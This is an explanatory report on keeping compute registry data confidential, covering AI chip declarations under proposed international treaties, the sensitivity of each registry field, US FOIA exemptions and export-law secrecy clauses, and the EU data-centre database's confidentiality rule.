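# Confidentiality of compute registry data and its transfer to international bodies

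## What a compute registry holds and who could be harmed by its release

A compute registry is a government record of AI chips, the data centres that hold them, and their owners and operators. AI chips are the specialised processors, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU, that companies use to train and run large AI models, and "compute" means the computing power they supply. Governments so far collect only fragments of this information. Most detailed proposals for an international agreement on AI would need a fuller record, because a state that promises to limit AI development has to show other states what hardware it has. Much of the information comes from private companies, which could lose business if competitors read it, and some of it concerns national defence. Confidentiality rules determine who may read the record, what they may do with it, and who is responsible if it leaks.

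### Why a treaty would draw on a registry

An AI model needs data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone with access can copy data and algorithms onto a disk, but computing power comes from chips, which have to be made, shipped and supplied with electricity. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that computing power is measurable and that only a few companies have much of it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that three firms make all the high-bandwidth memory these chips need and that one company, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips.

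A treaty can therefore set its limits in units of computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations a chip performs) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Enforcing these limits requires knowing where the chips are.

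Nuclear treaties provide the precedent for declarations under an AI treaty. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that states that have renounced nuclear weapons declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is. International inspectors then check these declarations by measurement and surveillance on site. An AI declaration would likewise be a formal statement of holdings and activities, and the treaty body that receives it would check it.

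Declarations matter because outsiders cannot trace every chip. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates in which 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips are matched to the company that owns them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are attributed to China as a whole, and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. The more chips a state declares and accounts for, the fewer it could be using in secret.

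Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry of chip locations, and five require reports on how owners use their chips. Their table shows no location registry for the eighth, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, although *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists chip registries among that proposal's tools. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described the international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation, and as of December 2026 no treaty body receives compute declarations. Within their own jurisdictions, the European Union collects energy figures from data centres in a common database, and US officials have proposed reporting rules for AI developers and large computing clusters.

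### The path from firm to foreign state

A company would first report to its national authority, the government office that collects such reports and deals with the treaty body. That office would check the reports, combine them into the state's declaration and send it to the treaty body. Staff there would compare the declaration with satellite images and inspectors' findings. They would then tell the other state parties some of what they learned, if only whether the declaration matched the evidence. Each transfer exposes the data to people who work for a different employer under different law.

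*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, distinguishes direct verification, in which foreign or international inspectors examine the activity themselves, from indirect verification, in which they rely on a domestic regulator. The inspecting side will tend to want direct access because it yields more reliable information, while the inspected side will tend to prefer going through its own regulator because that makes it easier to protect its most valuable secrets. The report leaves the choice open, but much of a confidentiality system depends on it. The treaty body might need only certificates and summaries if it relies on a domestic regulator, whereas its staff would see the company's own records if they inspected directly.

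### What the verification proposals would have states declare

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the simplest scheme. Each country reports the location of every data centre that houses AI chips, identifies and counts the chips inside, and keeps the list current. Owners or operators register their chips with a central regulator and update the entry whenever they sell any. Inspectors then visit and look for a random sample of the listed chips. The paper estimates that governments could set up such a registry in under a year.

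A national total would not be enough for this scheme, because an inspector can draw a sample only from a list of which chips should be in which building. Somebody outside the company therefore has to hold firm-level data, meaning data about an identifiable company or site. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the same work also advises governments to track chips rather than data centres, because many data centres do not train AI. For a treaty that limits training, Scher and Thiergart add a log of how the chips have been used, so that the operator can show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

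The registry described by Harack and colleagues holds a unique identifier for each chip and the name of its current owner. The identifier might be a secret key inside the chip, which the chip uses to sign messages. If inspectors need to update the registry only on rare visits, adhesive glitter and a photograph might be enough to identify a chip. Location is optional in this design because precise addresses alarm armed forces. A registry could record a rough position or what the report calls a "logical" location, where a state takes public responsibility for a chip and answers questions about it without disclosing where it is.

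*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the longest list of what to declare. Organisations that own or use thousands of AI chips would declare their ownership and use of large clusters. A declaration of use would cover model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training code, training data, data from users, and figures on how heavily the hardware was used. Nobody at the treaty body would read the weights or the code, because protected hardware would run the checks and release little more than whether they passed.

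Baker and colleagues consider declarations of ownership less sensitive than declarations of use, because the latter contain weights and algorithms, which are an AI company's core property. They say the same protective technology could cover ownership data "if desired". But ownership data is what a registry would contain, and without that technology it would sit in ordinary government files, protected only by law and office procedure.

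The proposals also differ on how many chips a holder must have to be covered. Baker and colleagues set the threshold at thousands of chips. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the lower threshold leaves little room for cheating, but it would also bring universities and small firms into the registry.

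### One facility, field by field

The table describes an imaginary data centre whose computing equipment draws 100 megawatts. The fields combine the information sought in the three verification reports with what an inspector would need on arrival, but no proposal prescribes exactly this set.

| Field | Sample entry | Who gains most from seeing it | Already public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The company that runs the site | Suppliers and customers looking for business; little harm | Usually, from permits or company statements |
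| Owner | One company for the building, another for the chips | Competitors, chip suppliers | Building often, chips less often |
| Location | Street address and coordinates | Thieves, saboteurs, rival states | Mostly for very large sites, often not for small ones |
| Chip models and counts | 57,000 chips of one model | Competitors, chip suppliers, thieves, rival states | As estimates, unless the company announces them |
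| Power capacity | 100 megawatts | Competitors, electricity suppliers | Often, with a margin of error |
| Network layout | Which chips connect to which, at what speed, and all outside links | Saboteurs and hackers, competitors | Hardly ever |
| Tenants | Two AI developers, with the share each rents | The tenants' competitors, other customers, rival states | Often secret |
| Large training runs | Dates, number of chips, total FLOP | Competitors, rival states | Rarely |

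Power capacity is the easiest technical field to reconstruct from outside. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out how that research organisation does it. Analysts count the cooling units on a satellite image, estimate how much heat each unit removes, and work back to the power of the equipment inside. At a Google building in Omaha they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and arrived at 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. To get from power to chips, they divide:

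number of chips = equipment power ÷ (power per chip × overhead)

The overhead covers the other processors, memory and network gear around each chip, and a factor of 1.74 is typical. If the imaginary site uses chips rated at 1,000 watts, its 100 megawatts would power about 57,000 of them. Epoch AI's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the real number is probably between 41,000 and 80,000 if the analyst has guessed the right chip.

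So the registry entry would give a competitor more precise figures, plus the chip model, which outsiders often have to infer from what the company was buying at the time. A chip supplier would learn how much the operator had bought from a rival manufacturer. Blacking out the chip count before release achieves little if the power figure remains, because readers can estimate the count from it.

Companies sometimes publish chip counts themselves. TechSpot quotes Elon Musk as saying that 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors were operational in connection with xAI's Colossus 2 site near Memphis, and the developer Crusoe published the number of chips at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, in its 2024 impact report. Elsewhere, outside estimates are incomplete. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.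 Some Amazon buildings have no cooling fans visible from above but can still house tens of thousands of chips. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts at first misidentified the type of cooling and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* considers permits and company publications insufficient alone and treats satellite images as an independent check on them.

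A site's size affects the sensitivity of its location more than that of any other registry field. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s. Below that, a registry entry may be the only document that links an address to AI chips. H100s cost about $31,000 each in 2025, or $500,000 for sixteen. Scher and Thiergart warn that stolen chips would be hard to find because they look like any other computer equipment from a distance. A leaked list of small sites would be far more useful to a thief than a list of large ones, which are easy to find anyway and can afford guards.

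The reports disagree somewhat about the risk from rival states. Baker and colleagues concede that an adversary could use declared addresses to choose military targets. They answer that the United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar risk and still told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and that deterrence and shielding would reduce the danger. The comparison is limited, because two governments made that exchange about military bases, whereas a treaty body with many members would hold the addresses of commercial buildings. The locations of the largest of these are mostly public already, though. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, for example, lists a November 2026 report on a single Huawei site, Horinger. Harack and colleagues worry more about chips in military use, because an armed force that depends on them will not want a foreign verifier to know where they all are. They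 also note that locations could help someone plan a cyberattack. They think disclosing exact locations may be politically tolerable for civilian businesses.

A treaty body would want to know a data center's network layout because large training runs need chips that exchange data quickly. Scher and Thiergart discuss groups of chips (128, for example) with fast links inside the group and slow links out of it. Such a group could answer users' questions, but its outside links would be too slow for it to join a bigger training run. To confirm this arrangement, an inspector would want to see the wiring plan. A saboteur could use the same plan to choose which connections to cut, and a competitor could use it to learn how the operator builds its clusters. Satellites cannot see the wiring, and a building permit would not normally include it.

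It is also hard for outsiders to tell who uses the chips at a site. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, and the terms on which a developer rents a site are often secret. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 at about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products. Tenant entries from all of Google's sites would reveal that division. A customer who learned that half a building stood empty could also press for a lower price.

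When a company that rents out chips files a report, it discloses information about its customers as well as itself. SpaceX, for example, develops its own AI models and also rents chips to Anthropic and Google, which compete with it. A law that lets only the reporting company object to a release would give these customers no say in whether their information is released.

A treaty with a FLOP limit most needs the entry on large training runs, which is probably also the entry developers would fight hardest to keep confidential. A competitor could use dates and chip numbers to guess the size of a developer's next model and roughly when to expect it, and a rival government could use them to judge how far ahead or behind it was. Developers often do not publish even the type of chip they use. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded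 models on the company's platform as of May 2026. Several laboratories, including DeepSeek, had reportedly trained on Huawei's Ascend chips without saying so in their documentation.

### Commercial secrecy, state security and the public's claim

People who want to keep a record closed may be protecting different things. A firm wants to protect confidential business information, meaning commercial, financial or technical facts whose release would harm the company that supplied them. The firm can waive this protection, as Musk did when he disclosed his chip count. The need for it also tends to fade, since a rival gains little from knowing which chips a company ran three years ago.

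A firm has no right to waive the state's security interests. Harack and colleagues describe a tradeoff between transparency and security, in which the information that proves compliance may also expose a state's weaknesses. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared that they would learn how his security apparatus worked. The tradeoff is smaller where foreign intelligence services already know what an inspection would show. They plausibly know the address of a gigawatt data centre but are much less likely to know its wiring.

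Commercial secrets can also obstruct a treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, and Harack and colleagues say one of the main reasons is that inspectors would have had to gather information on the civilian biotechnology industry, potentially including trade secrets. They are more hopeful about AI, and expect that methods strong enough to reassure armed forces and intelligence agencies could protect companies in most cases. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could let both states and firms avoid exposing their secrets. These arguments are convincing for calculations inside protected hardware but less so for a registry, because a company also has to worry about readers who matter less to a military, such as a tax office at home, a journalist with a records request, or an official who leaves for a competitor.

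The public also has an interest in disclosure, which conflicts with both kinds of secrecy. People who live near a data centre breathe the exhaust of its diesel generators, and their local government may have granted it a tax reduction. In the United States, such concerns have already put a good deal of information on the public record. Air-quality permits commonly list the number of backup generators and the capacity of each, and the applications often include blueprints, the address and the owner's name. These local concerns most strongly support disclosing location, power and emissions, and give little reason to disclose who rents which chips. Citizens may also want to know whether their government is complying with a treaty.

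Companies and governments can disagree about whether a single registry entry should be confidential. A company may be willing to publish a chip count that its government would rather classify, or may ask officials to withhold a power figure that local residents have already seen in the permit.

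## Shielding firms' reports from public requests in the United States

A company's chip count becomes a government record once a federal agency receives it. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966, anyone, including competitors and foreigners, may request a copy without giving a reason. The agency must release the record unless one of nine exemptions applies, and if the requester sues, the agency must prove to a judge that it was right to refuse. Companies usually rely on Exemption 4, which covers confidential commercial information. Exemption 3 applies where another federal statute protects the information, and it gives much stronger protection than Exemption 4 if Congress has worded that statute well.

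### One request for a chip count, step by step

Suppose the operator of the imaginary 100-megawatt data centre has reported its 57,000 chips to the Department of Commerce, and no special secrecy law covers the report. A competitor then requests it. Commerce has 20 working days to respond, though agencies often take longer. FOIA requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, so Commerce cannot withhold the whole report just because one entry is sensitive. Officials would go through it entry by entry, and they would have little reason to withhold an address or a power figure that a local permit already discloses.

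Officials would use Exemption 4 to withhold the chip count itself. It covers trade secrets, as well as privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from a "person", which includes a company. A chip count is commercial on any reading, but some information that companies report is not. In 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided that federal contractors' figures on the race and sex of their workers were not commercial information.

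The requirement that information be "obtained from a person" could be harder for a registry to meet. In 2010 another appeals court, the Second Circuit, ordered the Federal Reserve to release details of its emergency loans to banks because the Federal Reserve had generated those records itself. By the same reasoning, a count that a government inspector made on site or analysts made from satellite images might fall outside Exemption 4, even if it matched the operator's own figure.

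Officials would next have to decide whether the count is confidential. From 1974 to 2019, most courts asked whether release would likely cause substantial harm to the company's competitive position or make it harder for the government to get such information in the future. The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm requirement in Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media (2019). The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each grocery store took in food stamps every year. A trial judge ordered the department to release the figures because she did not think the harm to the stores would be substantial. The department did not appeal, so a grocers' trade association took the case to the Supreme Court.

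The association won, with six of the nine justices reading "confidential" in its ordinary sense of private or secret. They held that information qualifies at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Under this test, the operator would have to show that it does not publish its chip counts and limits who sees them. The developer of the Stargate site in Abilene could not show this for the chip count in its own impact report. An outside estimate is a weaker objection to a claim of confidentiality, because the operator has not confirmed the figure.

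The Court left open whether private information loses its protection if the company hands it over without any assurance of confidentiality. It did not need to decide, because the government had given the stores that assurance. Under Justice Department guidance from 2019, an assurance can be implied, and an agency's silence does not necessarily defeat a claim of confidentiality, but a clear warning that the agency will publish the information generally does. Lower courts have not settled the question, but a national authority can easily avoid it by printing a promise of confidentiality on the reporting form.

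Even if the count is confidential, Commerce might still have to release it. A 2016 amendment to FOIA lets an agency withhold exempt information only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if a law prohibits release. The Supreme Court did not apply the amendment in the Argus Leader case because the newspaper had made its request before the amendment. Judges have since disagreed about what counts as harm under Exemption 4. A federal court in California decided in 2019 that the loss of privacy was enough harm. The Second Circuit, in Seife v. Food and Drug Administration (2022), required commercial or financial harm to the company. This reading restores part of the test that the Supreme Court had removed, though the harm no longer has to be substantial.

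The operator should therefore be ready to explain what a competitor or a chip supplier would gain from the exact count, beyond the estimates outsiders can already make. That will be harder if the count is several years old.

Commerce would also have to warn the operator before releasing anything the operator had marked as confidential. A 1987 executive order by President Reagan requires agencies to notify the company that submitted the information, give it time to object, and explain in writing if they overrule the objection. Only the submitter is entitled to this warning. AI developers that rent space in the building are not, even if the report names them and releasing the entry about tenants may harm them more than it harms the operator.

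If Commerce rejects the objection, the operator can sue to stop the release. In Chrysler v. Brown (1979), the carmaker tried to block the release of hiring reports it had filed as a government contractor. The Supreme Court held that FOIA's exemptions allow agencies to withhold information but do not require them to, so a company cannot sue under FOIA. The Court held that it can instead sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on agency conduct, by arguing that the release would be unlawful. Companies usually cite the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for officials to release business secrets without authority. The judge normally looks only at the record the agency compiled, so the written objection is the operator's main chance to present evidence.

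### Why a statute that names the data is firmer

An agency that relies on Exemption 3 has to show only that a statute qualifies under the exemption and covers the record. It does not have to show that the operator kept the count private or received an assurance, and Congress excluded Exemption 3 from the foreseeable-harm test.

Hundreds of federal statutes serve this purpose, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 3*, a legal guide for people who request records. To qualify, a statute must leave officials no discretion about withholding, set particular criteria for withholding, or refer to particular types of information to be withheld. A statute enacted after 28 October 2009 must also cite Exemption 3.

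The wording of the statute decides these cases. Census law qualifies because it forbids officials to use people's answers for anything but statistics. The Department of the Interior lost when it tried to withhold the locations of pygmy owl nests under the Endangered Species Act, because the Act has no provision on withholding information. A registry law that required firms to report addresses but had no provision on disclosure would have the same defect. The Trade Secrets Act does not qualify either, because it lets agencies decide which releases are authorised and because its list of protected matters is too broad. An agency cannot fill the gap with its own regulation, because courts accept only rules that the legislature affirmatively adopted.

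Congress has already had to rewrite one secrecy clause in export law. Section 7(c) of the Export Administration Act of 1969 covered all information that officials obtained under the Act, and let them release it if they decided that withholding it was contrary to the national interest. A court held that the clause gave officials too much discretion and did not single out any type of information. In 1979 Congress passed a new clause, section 12(c), which covered only information about licence applications. It still let the Secretary of Commerce release that information in the national interest, but the courts accepted it.

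The leading decision is the D.C. Circuit's *WI Proj Nuc Arms v. COMM* (2003), a suit by a research group that tracks arms exports. The Eleventh Circuit sided with Commerce when two Florida newspapers asked which companies held licences to export to Cuba and what they were selling. Both disputes were harder than necessary because the 1979 Act had lapsed for several years and the President had kept its rules in force under emergency powers. The Department of Justice's guide to Exemption 3 explains that the D.C. Circuit had to find that the emergency statute qualified as well. To avoid this problem, a registry's secrecy clause should not depend on an Act that can expire.

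### Two clauses that could cover compute reports

Two federal laws contain secrecy clauses that could apply to reports on AI chips. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President collect information from industry for national defence, including for studies of what American industry can supply. Its secrecy clause is section 705(d), listed in the U.S. Code under *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 governs exports of sensitive goods, and its secrecy clause is section 1761(h), listed in the Code under *Enforcement*.

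| | Section 705(d), Defense Production Act | Section 1761(h), Export Control Reform Act |
|---|---|---|
| Information covered | Anything the President obtains under section 705 | Information connected with licences, reporting and record-keeping duties, enforcement and other operations under the Act |
| What makes it secret | The President deems it confidential, or the company asks for confidential treatment | Nothing further; secrecy is automatic |
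| Who can lift secrecy, and when | The President, if withholding is contrary to the interest of the national defence | The Secretary of Commerce, if release is in the national interest |
| Cites Exemption 3 | No, and a law this old does not need to | Yes |
| Penalty in the clause | For wilful disclosure, up to $10,000, one year in prison, or both | None |
| Duration | Ends unless Congress renews it | No end date |

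Section 705(d) has its own penalty, and a company can invoke it by asking, but it is the weaker of the two against a FOIA request. Its wording is very close to that of the 1969 export clause that failed in court. It covers everything the President gathers under a broad power, and it lets him release the information if he thinks secrecy no longer serves national defence. A requester would have a good argument that it is not an Exemption 3 statute. Still, agencies sometimes rely on clauses that no court has approved. For example, the Department of Commerce's list of Exemption 3 statutes gives no court ruling for the clause that protects filings with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States.

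If section 705(d) failed under Exemption 3, it would still help a company under Exemption 4. The statute obliges officials to respect a request for confidential treatment, which looks like the assurance of privacy in Argus Leader. Because the clause also prohibits disclosure, it ought to satisfy the 2016 amendment without proof of harm. A company suing to stop a release could cite it as the law the agency would break. The company would still have to show that its chip count was commercial and private, and that the information came from the company.

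Section 1761(h) is better drafted for this purpose because it lists the kinds of information it covers, requires withholding and cites the exemption. A chip report would fall under its specific words about reporting requirements, so protection would not depend on the phrase "other operations", which a requester might call as sweeping as the language of 1969. The clause protects information regardless of whom it concerns, so it also covers information about tenants in an operator's report.

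The Export Control Reform Act is poorly suited to a national registry, however, because it regulates exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. The government would struggle to use it to make an operator in Ohio report chips that the operator bought from an American supplier and does not plan to ship abroad. The Defense Production Act covers that operator but gives its report weaker protection.

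The section of the U.S. Code after the export clause exempts functions under the Export Control Reform Act from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, on which Chrysler v. Brown relies. If the Secretary decided that releasing an operator's report was in the national interest, the government could argue that the operator had no right to challenge the decision. The operator might answer that releasing records is a function under FOIA, not under export law. The requester does not face this problem, because the exemption does not extend to FOIA. The export clause therefore gives a report strong protection while the Secretary wants to keep it secret, but may leave the company with little recourse if the Secretary decides to release it.

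Both clauses allow information to be shared within the federal government. In *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act*, the Justice Department interpreted the 1979 clause as barring release to the public but not to other federal agencies. Section 1761(h) explicitly does not authorise withholding information from Congress. The chair or senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction can obtain a report that names individual companies. The committee may publish confidential material only if its full membership decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest.

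An August 2025 amendment to the *Licensing* section of the U.S. Code requires the Commerce Department to routinely tell two congressional committees who applied for each licence, what the item was, who would use it and where, and roughly what it was worth. The requirement covers exports to companies that are on US restriction lists and located in arms-embargoed countries, and it has its own confidentiality clause.

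### The 2024 proposal and the 2026 export rule

The United States came closest to a domestic compute registry in September 2024, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a reporting rule. Companies would have reported every quarter if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They would also have reported any computing cluster with fast internal links that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. About 50,000 H100s reach that speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so the imaginary data centre would have been over the threshold. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which led to the proposal, called for companies to report the location and total computing power of each large cluster. Anyone who knew the chip model could have worked out the number of chips from the total computing power.

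The proposal relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, so companies would have had to depend on section 705(d) and, if that failed, on Exemption 4. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and the rule never took effect, so the courts never had to decide how well those protections would have worked. A future administration could use the same power again if the Act is in force. Section 705 lets the President demand information for two years after the Act ends, but it has no comparable provision for keeping reports already filed secret.

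Commerce has continued to collect data on chips through export controls. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* set new checks for the companies that make and package advanced chips. *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes the quarterly reports on certain chip designers that accompany these checks. Such reports help officials see whose chips a factory is making, but not which data centres the chips end up in.

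The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) comes closer to a registry for chips abroad. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Chips going to companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the required reports are filed. Johnson reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) that Commerce cited the Export Control Reform Act as its authority. The reports therefore fall under a reporting requirement of that Act, and section 1761(h) protects them automatically.

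Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the reporting duty falls on the exporter, re-exporter or transferor. When an American cloud company buys chips for a site in Malaysia, its supplier may therefore be the one that files the report. If Commerce considered releasing that report, the 1987 order would require it to warn the supplier. The cloud company would receive a warning only if it had filed the report itself or if officials chose to consult it.

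Commerce will also receive information about data centres' customers, because the rule requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre that provides significant computing power to companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Data centres and chip sellers have to find out who owns their customers, and some of what they learn will end up in licence applications, which Section 1761(h) also covers.

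Exporters also file electronic export information about their shipments with the government, and the Code of Federal Regulations exempts this information from public disclosure unless the Secretary of Commerce decides otherwise. Because of these protections, even a friendly government may not know who is importing chips into its own territory. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that in late 2026 Malaysia asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips into the country. Malaysia's trade minister told parliament that officials were struggling to enforce the new American rules without proper records of the customers. FOIA does not settle Malaysia's request, because a government asking another government for help is in a different legal position from a member of the public asking for records.

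### Reports to state governments

FOIA applies only to federal agencies. When a company reports to a state, that state's records law governs access to the report, and a federal exemption normally has no effect. A state can exempt reports in the same law that requires them, as California did in SB 53, in force since January 2026. The law applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the largest must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. SB 53 itself exempts these documents, along with reports from whistleblowers, from the California Public Records Act.

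The exemption would not cover a chip registry, because it applies only to the reports it lists, and chip declarations are not among them. An operator required to report its chip count to a California agency would have to rely on general rules. It could claim a trade secret, or the agency could argue that the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the interest in disclosure. A judge would have to decide these claims case by case, much as under Exemption 4. Other states might use different tests, and if a company reports the same count to several states, the public could obtain it from whichever state protects it least.

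The Homeland Security Act protects critical infrastructure information that companies voluntarily give the government from public disclosure, and the protection continues when a federal agency passes the information to a state. A compulsory registry could not use that law, which covers only voluntary submissions, but Congress could copy its rule for information passed to states.

### What the drafter of a registry law has to decide

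Congress would first have to decide whether to write a new secrecy clause or rely on an existing one. A new clause is worth the effort for a domestic registry because neither existing clause firmly protects domestic chip reports. The new clause would have to be in a statute and cite Exemption 3. Congress did something similar for reports under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in the U.S. Code's *Freedom of Information Act exemption for certain Convention information*.

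If the clause simply covered all information in the registry, a court might treat it like the export clause of 1969. It would be safer to list the protected entries: chip models and counts, network layout, tenants, and large training runs. The list should also include what inspectors find for themselves, because Exemption 4 might not protect it. Small sites are much harder to find than large ones, so Congress could protect the addresses of sites below a stated size, such as 10 megawatts, and publish the other addresses, along with power and emissions figures.

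National totals are harder to classify as protected or public. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, tax law still protects a return after the taxpayer's name is deleted, but it does not protect a statistical compilation that conceals the taxpayer's identity. A registry law could use the same distinction. It would have to account for the fact that a few companies own most of the chips, so a total for one region might in effect be a single company's count.

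The most contentious decision would be who may authorize disclosure. Both existing clauses leave this to the executive branch, in terms so broad that a company cannot predict what it will decide. The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of information* (2019), which protects exporters that apply for a certificate under antitrust law, is a better model. It exempts their information from FOIA outright and lists the cases in which officials may disclose commercial secrets, such as requests from Congress, court proceedings and the company's consent. A registry law would need to add the treaty body to the list. An unforeseen emergency might then require new legislation, but companies would know in advance who could receive their reports.

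Companies should be able to contest the use of any discretion that remains. The law could require notice to everyone whose secrets are in a report, including tenants and chip buyers, and give them an express right to sue before release. Unlike the export law, it should allow judicial review.

The drafter must also decide what happens when a company forgets to ask for secrecy. People who comment on the November 2026 rule have to start the name of a confidential file with "BC", and the Bureau of Industry and Security will assume that a file without a valid prefix is public. That default is reasonable for comments on a public rule, but in a registry it could expose a chip count because a clerk mistyped a file name. The protected entries should therefore be secret whether or not anyone has marked them. The law could end the protection of chip counts after a fixed number of years, unless the company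 or a security agency gives a reason to extend it, so that records don't stay closed long after they have lost their commercial value.

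## Shielding facility reports from public requests in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union runs a database of individual data centres that is the closest existing thing to a compute registry, although the EU set it up to track energy and water use rather than AI. A secrecy clause written for the database keeps every figure about a single site from the public. Lawyers, journalists and members of the European Parliament dispute whether the clause is legal, mainly because some of the figures are environmental, and European law gives people a stronger right to environmental information than to most other government records. A compute registry that recorded electricity use could face the same objection in the EU and in the United Kingdom, which kept very similar rules when it left the EU.

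### What operators report and who may see it

The Energy Efficiency Directive, an EU law of 2023, required the creation of the database. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), issued under the directive by the European Commission, the EU's executive, sets out the technical rules. Operators must report on any data centre whose installed computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. That is about 290 AI chips on the assumptions used for the imaginary 100-megawatt data centre. The threshold is far below the thousands of chips that Baker and colleagues propose for treaty declarations, but well above the 16 H100s in MIRI's draft treaty.

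The first reports were due in September 2024, and operators must now report on the previous calendar year by 15 May. They file a separate report for every site and, on a shared campus, for every data centre. Each report gives the site's name, owner, operator, municipality and opening month. It also gives the power demand, the floor area, the energy use of the whole site and of the computing equipment alone, the energy supplied by backup generators, and figures on water, reused heat and renewable energy. Operators also report the computing and storage capacity of their servers and the amount of spare electrical and cooling equipment, which could help a saboteur.

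Operators do not report the most sensitive entries of a compute registry, which are chip models and counts, network layout, tenants and training runs. They rate their servers with a standard performance benchmark rather than counting AI chips. A landlord whose customers bring their own servers may collect the customers' figures anonymously. The power figure is still sensitive because it gives a rough idea of the chip count.

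The Commission can read all the reports, and each member state can read those from its own territory. The public gets only totals and averages for each country and for the EU as a whole. Article 5(5) of the regulation obliges the Commission and the member states concerned to keep confidential all information on individual data centres that operators send to the database. It also classes this information as commercially confidential under two access laws, one for documents held by EU institutions and one for environmental information held by national authorities. If officials apply the clause as written, they do not have to ask whether a release would harm the operator, and the operator does not have to mark anything as secret.

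The clause has some of the same gaps as American law. It covers only what operators communicate, so a power reading that a national inspector took on site would need other protection. It sets no penalty for officials who leak and no date for secrecy to end. It does not mention foreign governments or international organisations, so whether the EU could pass a report to them depends on other law.

Even the published totals can reveal figures for individual sites. The regulation withholds the average for a type or size of data centre unless the group contains at least three sites. This rule counts sites, not companies, so all three could belong to one operator. It also does not apply to national totals for power demand, energy use and water use. In a country with only two reporting sites, each operator could subtract its own figures from the totals and learn the other's.

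### How the clause got into the regulation

An early draft from December 2023, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023), had no secrecy clause. It provided for public totals and gave the Commission and the member states the same access they have now. It would have required the operators of shared data centres to publish their figures as well as report them. If it had become law, a journalist could have asked for one site's water use, and officials would have had to decide the request under the ordinary exceptions.

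Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, commented on the draft at the start of 2024. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) found that both had proposed the same new article, which classified all information on individual data centres as commercially confidential. The Commission's final text of March 2024 included the article almost word for word.

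The Commission told the two journalists that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. An unnamed EU official added that the Commission had analysed the comments and adopted a text that reflected them, as it usually does. The December draft only partly supports this account. It would have kept single-site figures out of the public part of the database, but it did not require officials to refuse requests for them. The new paragraph added that requirement. In early 2025, a senior Commission official emailed national authorities, stressing that they had to keep the figures for individual data centres confidential.

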